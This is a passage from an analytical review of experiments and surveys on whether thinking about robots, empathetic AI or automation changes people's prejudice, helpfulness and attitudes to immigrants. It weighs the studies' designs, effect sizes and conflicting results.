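Kim and McGill also measured choices with real consequences. In an experiment with 280 people, some read that AI can respond to emotion with remarkable empathy, and others read that it can't truly feel. All of them then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. Among those who had read about empathetic AI, 65% chose an Amazon card, compared with 52% of the others (p = .036). On a scale from 0 (a pure object) to 100 (a fully developed human),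 those who had read about empathetic AI placed the average person at 78, and the others at 83.

None of the five main experiments had a control group that read or saw nothing about AI. So the gap in humanness could mean that empathetic AI lowered people's view of humans, or that the article on AI's lack of feeling raised it, which would be another case of contrast. The best evidence that empathetic AI lowered it comes from an experiment in which 651 people read about a therapy program that responds to emotions, a program that makes medical diagnoses, or a plain program for analysing surveys. Only the therapy program made people seem less human than the survey program did (3.12 against 2.86, where higher scores mean less human). The diagnosis program, at 2.92, made no detectable difference.

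Kim and McGill asked about people in general, so their results bear on prejudice only indirectly. Someone who thinks everyone is a bit more mechanical need not think worse of Muslims than of Christians. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that any robot will serve as a contrast to humans. In *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, Dolan (2025) quotes Kim as saying that the issue arises when people judge humans and AI by "the same standard of 'humanness'".

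This makes Study 6 puzzling, because its robots were humanlike enough to marry people and panhumanism still rose. Kim and McGill suggest that very humanlike robots might threaten people's sense of what makes them human, and that people might respond by insisting on the humanity of others, but they did not test this. If their explanation is wrong, Jackson and colleagues' argument fits factory robots better than it fits chatbots such as Replika, which its makers designed to respond to users' emotions.

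### Does befriending a robot improve attitudes to people?

Contact with a robot might also reduce prejudice without leading people to contrast humans with robots. Psychologists have found that friendly contact with one outgroup can improve attitudes toward other outgroups that a person has never met. Researchers in Turkey tested whether the same is true for contact with a robot.

In their first experiment, 52 students talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. Student and robot took turns asking each other five questions, and the robot's questions gradually became more personal. Another 51 students never met the robot. Afterwards, all the students rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt toward social robots and other groups, 13 of them human.

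The conversation made students warmer toward social robots but not toward people. Refugees and criminals, whom the researchers grouped together because participants rated them similarly, scored 34.3 after the conversation and 34.1 without it. A group that included homeless, elderly and disabled people scored 76.0 after the conversation and 76.7 without it.

A second experiment, with 148 adults from the wider community, also found no overall change in attitudes to human groups. As in Study 5, though, there were significant indirect effects. People who had talked with the robot felt more sympathy for robots, which was associated with warmer feelings toward a set of groups that included elderly and disabled people. They also trusted robots more, but trust was associated with cooler feelings toward the same groups. Because these effects ran in opposite directions, reporting only one could suggest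 either that befriending a robot reduces prejudice or that it increases it.

The second experiment also included 49 people who sat in a room with the silent robot for a couple of minutes while they filled in a form. Their situation was closer to what Jackson and colleagues studied, because they could see a robot but had no chance to befriend it. They rated refugees and criminals at 34.8, compared with 29.3 among the 50 people who never saw the robot, but the differences between conditions were not significant. With about 50 people per group, an effect as small as *d* = 0.26 would go undetected about three times in four.

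## Why do other studies link automation to more hostility?

Jackson and colleagues reported some of the evidence against the robot argument in the same article in which they made it. They found that, among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger rises in explicit prejudice, the kind people openly admit to. Rising unemployment partly explained the link. Other researchers have found that people who worry about automation tend to be more hostile to immigrants.

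Perceived threat probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Most of the studies that link automation to more hostility concern people who see machines as a danger, and a person can think about robots without feeling endangered. But threat doesn't explain everything, because two experiments that used very similar news articles had opposite results.

The 37-country result and the experiments could both be right, because a country can automate, lose jobs and become more prejudiced even if thinking about robots makes each person slightly more tolerant. Comparing countries also can't establish that automation caused the rise in prejudice, since countries that automated quickly may have changed in many other ways.

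The role of unemployment is uncertain too. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, by Gray, Yam and colleagues, cites one study in which robots increased jobs at Spanish manufacturers by 10%. In another, each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points.

### Worry about automation and hostility to immigrants

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used existing data from the United States and Europe, collected between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was more harmful to workers also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this remained true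 after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about unions, inflation and companies sending jobs overseas.

In Jackson and colleagues' Study 1, by contrast, people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced. The older surveys deserve much more weight because they cover three decades and far more people, and because the negative correlations in Study 1 may come from the way the researchers centred the answers. General anxiety can also create a positive correlation in surveys, since someone who worries about everything will worry about both machines and immigrants. But such a person would also worry about inflation, so the adjustments should remove much of this bias.

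Gamez-Djokic and Waytz then ran four studies on why the two attitudes go together. People concerned about automation were more supportive of restrictive immigration policies, and two kinds of perceived threat from immigrants helped explain the link. Realistic threat concerns jobs and money, as in realistic group conflict theory. Symbolic threat concerns values, identity and status. Automation could increase symbolic threat by changing what work means, for example if hard work and self-reliance become less valued.

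In the final study, participants imagined a company that needed to cut costs through layoffs. Some read that it would restructure and shrink some departments, while others read that it would adopt technology to automate many tasks. Participants then said what percentage of different kinds of workers the company should lay off. Those who had read about automation chose a larger percentage for immigrants.

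Both versions involve layoffs, so job losses alone can't explain the difference. Hostility may not explain it either. If participants pictured immigrants in routine jobs, immigrants may have fared worse because participants thought machines could do those jobs most easily.

### Robots as a group or as an economic change

Jackson and colleagues offer three explanations for the conflicting findings. The first is that the effect depends on how people picture automation. A humanoid robot in a factory may look like a member of a separate group, which draws attention to what humans share. A self-checkout counter looks more like an economic change, so it may make people think about competition for jobs.

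This explanation fits some of the evidence. The layoff experiment was about "new technology", while Studies 3 and 4 asked people to judge humanoid robots or share money with robot workers. Study 2 fits less well, because its "Here to Stay" article was about robots taking jobs, and people who read it still showed less prejudice.

Xu and colleagues showed 270 people in China one of two videos. In one, robots walked, opened doors, carried boxes and talked with people. In the other, robots failed at their tasks. People who saw the capable robots then placed less value on helping others (5.20 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale, p = .023). This result fits badly with the idea that seeing robots as a group makes people kinder, because robots that can hold a conversation should be easy to see as a group.

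However, the clumsy robots may have been funnier, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how much people enjoyed the video (p = .059). The questions were also about helping people in general rather than prejudice.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people don't credit robots with full minds, so they keep dividing humans into groups instead of treating robots as a rival group. Kim and McGill's experiments point to the opposite risk, that a robot with apparent feelings makes humans seem more mechanical. If both are right, robots can reduce prejudice only if people see them as a separate group, but not as so human that the contrast disappears.

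It is hard to say what this explanation predicts for AI without a body. Software that sorts job applications has no face and resembles the self-checkout counter, so it should tend to increase prejudice. A chatbot has no body either, but it holds conversations, and people may well see it as a social being. They can also still contrast it with humans, because it isn't flesh and blood.

Software may also be less threatening than robots. *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported pilot studies in which algorithms generally threatened people less than robots did. Those studies predate ChatGPT, which Gray and colleagues, writing just after its release, thought had the most concrete potential to replace white-collar jobs of all the AI systems they had reviewed.

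People may not see a chatbot as a competitor or a rival group. Jeboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read a news story about immigration that went against their views. They agreed with it more when it came from a chatbot than from a news website, perhaps because they expect machines to be impartial. If people see a chatbot as an impartial source, its effect on prejudice would depend mostly on what it tells them.

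### Do people know that machines took their jobs?

Jackson and colleagues' second explanation, which Castelo also gave VICE, is that prejudice may fall only if people know that machines, not foreigners, are taking their jobs.

Some evidence suggests that people misplace the blame. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2021) analysed the 2016 American National Election Studies survey. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want immigration restricted, even after she adjusted for the standard explanations of these views.

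She cites an estimate that productivity gains from new technology caused more than 85% of US manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010, while trade caused 13%. Yet in a 2017 survey, only 26% of Americans knew that factory output had grown while factory employment fell.

Wu argues that politicians have little reason to correct the mistake. Foreigners are easy to blame, and a border wall or a tariff sounds like a remedy. It is much harder to persuade voters that efficiency is bad for them, and few would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers.

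Her survey results show that people in threatened jobs want less immigration. She infers from this that they blame the wrong cause, but it doesn't follow that they would change their minds if they learned the real cause.

Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* describes three studies in which Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, told people about potential job losses from automation. Their views on immigration and trade did not change, even when they saw evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. They also did not become more supportive of retraining programmes. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main driver of support for Donald Trump, and that feeling threatened by outgroups could matter more.

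Views on policy are probably harder to shift than feelings, so these results don't rule out a small effect on how anxious people feel about immigrants. But they count against the idea that people will stop blaming foreigners once they know about the machines.

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's work is a bigger problem for the idea that people are hostile because they don't know about automation. People who worry about automation already know about it, and in the surveys they were more hostile to immigrants than other people were. In the layoff experiment, participants read that the company was bringing in machines and still chose to lay off more immigrants. Ignorance may explain some of the hostility, but there is little sign that learning about automation removes it.

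### Does threat have a different effect from salience?

The remaining explanation separates salience (how much robots are on a person's mind) from the belief that robots are dangerous. As in their newspaper commentary, Jackson and colleagues held that threat isn't necessary for the effect, because prejudice also fell in Studies 3 and 4, which used non-threatening materials. They did not claim that threat reverses the effect, and in reporting Studies 5 and 6 they use "robot salience" and "robot threat" for the same condition.

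Xu and colleagues argue that robots may bring people together when the threat they pose is not prominent, but that people become less willing to help each other once they feel threatened. Part of their evidence is a 2012 survey of 26,751 people in the European Union. Those who saw robots as more threatening were less supportive of humanitarian aid for people outside the EU (r = −.15). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including country, education and general attitude to robots.

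In their Study 4, 270 people wrote at least 100 Chinese characters about robots, half on how robots might threaten them and half on robots helping people. Those who wrote about threats were less willing to help in everyday situations, such as giving directions when running late (4.86 versus 5.11 on a seven-point scale, p = .023).

Xu and colleagues then tested what mediated the effect. The indirect effect through fear for humanity's future, which they call collective angst, was −0.29. The indirect effect through panhumanism, measured with overlapping circles much like those in Jackson and colleagues' Study 6, was −0.05 (95% confidence interval from −0.132 to 0.004).

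They take this to rule out panhumanism, but the interval barely includes zero. At its lower end, panhumanism would account for about half of the total difference of 0.25. Both groups also wrote about robots, so threat varied much more than salience. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people feel closer to humanity when they think about robots than when they don't.

Study 5 is the most direct challenge, because Xu and colleagues modelled its news pages on the articles in Jackson and colleagues' Study 2. Each participant read one page, wrote down the initials of someone from their ingroup or an outgroup, and rated how important it was to help that person and make them happy.

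| | Jackson and colleagues, Study 2 | Xu and colleagues, Study 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 323 people on Mechanical Turk | 400 people on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform |
| Main article | Robots are taking human jobs | Robots will take human jobs and are a real threat to humans |
| Comparison article | The rise of robots is largely a myth | Robots are unlikely to take jobs and are no real threat |
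| Outcome | Attitudes to groups such as immigrants | Willingness to help one person from an outgroup |
| Result of the main article | Less prejudice, by about 0.2 standard deviations | Less willingness to help, by about 0.3 standard deviations |

Willingness to help the outgroup member fell from 4.26 to 3.76 with the threatening article. Willingness to help ingroup members did not change, and the difference between the two effects was just significant (p = .046). Many participants may have named an ingroup member very close to them, whom they would want to help whatever they had read.

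The reported p-value for the outgroup alone is .007, but that test pools the outgroup ratings with the ingroup ratings, which varied much less. Using only the outgroup's means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about .04, so the evidence is about as fragile as in Jackson and colleagues' Study 2.

Salience can't easily explain the two experiments' conflicting results, because everyone in both read about robots. The Chinese article presented robots more explicitly as a threat, which may be enough to explain the difference. The countries and the outcomes also differed. Someone with milder views of immigrants may still dislike a particular acquaintance from another group, or not want to help them.

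All five experiments by Xu and colleagues compare threatening robots with harmless, clumsy or helpful ones. None has a group that saw or read nothing about robots, so the threatening robots may have made people less helpful, or the others may have made them more helpful. The same doubt applies to their test of actual behaviour, in which 161 university students wrote letters to encourage children in poor, remote areas. Students who had first written about threatening robots produced letters averaging 72 characters, compared with 121 for those who had written about helpful robots (p = .043).

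Yam and colleagues used a better design for separating threat from salience. They gave each of 343 working parents of students in Singapore one of three articles, on robots in business, advanced robots with no mention of business, or work culture. Only the article on robots in business increased job insecurity (3.64, against 3.12 in each of the other groups), so people can think about robots without worrying more about their jobs. The researchers did not measure prejudice, but a study using the same three articles could test whether prejudice rises with threat and falls with salience alone.

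### Robots and the wish for hierarchy

Xu, Yu and three other researchers also tested whether the threat of robots makes people want more hierarchy, meaning clear ranks with some people above others. In *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, Dolan (2026) describes their three experiments, which had 270, 400 and 458 participants.

The first experiment used a threatening article titled "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" and another titled "Robots: Just a Fad?". Readers of the threatening article felt less control over their lives, and people who felt less control preferred hierarchy more strongly. In the second experiment, the threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy among people who then wrote about an everyday routine, but not among those who wrote about a time when they had felt in control.

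In the third study, the researchers showed people videos of capable or clumsy robots and gave them an essay about society. The capable robots increased people's preference for hierarchy when the essay described a disordered society without adequate laws for AI, but made no significant difference when it described a society with strong laws that could handle the technology.

These results are only indirect evidence about prejudice, because someone can want clear ranks at work without thinking less of immigrants. All the participants were Chinese, and Yu told Dolan that people in more egalitarian Western societies might react differently.

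The third experiment suggests another possible reason for the disagreement between studies. People may react badly to robots mainly when they doubt that their society can cope. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a common threat brings groups together when resources seem sufficient and divides them when resources seem scarce. In Jackson and colleagues' Study 4, everyone had a basic salary and only bonuses were at stake, whereas people in the layoff experiment were about to lose their jobs. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways, but it fits their results at least as well as an explanation based on the difference between a robot and a checkout counter.

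### Later work by Jackson and Gray

Jackson and Gray also co-wrote the study by Yam and colleagues, which is mostly about the harm robots may do at work. Its main evidence on how people treat each other comes from 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer, who answered short surveys three times a day for ten working days.

On days when the engineers reported more use of robots, they felt less secure in their jobs. When they felt less secure, they reported more incivility, such as putting a co-worker down. The indirect effect of robots on incivility through job insecurity was small but positive (.04).

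Overall, though, the engineers were more civil on days with more robots. The direct effect on incivility was −.11, which outweighs the indirect effect, and the simple correlation was −.22. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that there may be competing mechanisms, such as robots making the job easier. The study is good evidence that robots can make people insecure, but not that they make a workplace less civil. Like Study 5 of the 2020 article, it found an indirect effect without a matching total effect.

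Gray has since presented the 2020 claim as one of several possibilities. He and Yam wrote their handbook chapter with Waytz, whose own research links automation to hostility toward immigrants. They write that the threat of replacement by machines might change very little, might tear society apart (citing Gamez-Djokic and Waytz), or might lead groups to cooperate (citing Jackson and colleagues). They call for more research.

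The chapter also gives a different account of why robots might unite people. Gray and colleagues write that the hopeful possibility "rests on the idea that robots function as a threat to all humans", whereas Jackson and colleagues concluded in 2020 that prejudice can fall without a shared threat. In the Chinese experiments, people who found robots more threatening became less helpful, the opposite of what should happen if unity depends on threat. But if unity depends only on contrast with robots, those experiments barely test the idea, because they always compared one kind of robot with another.
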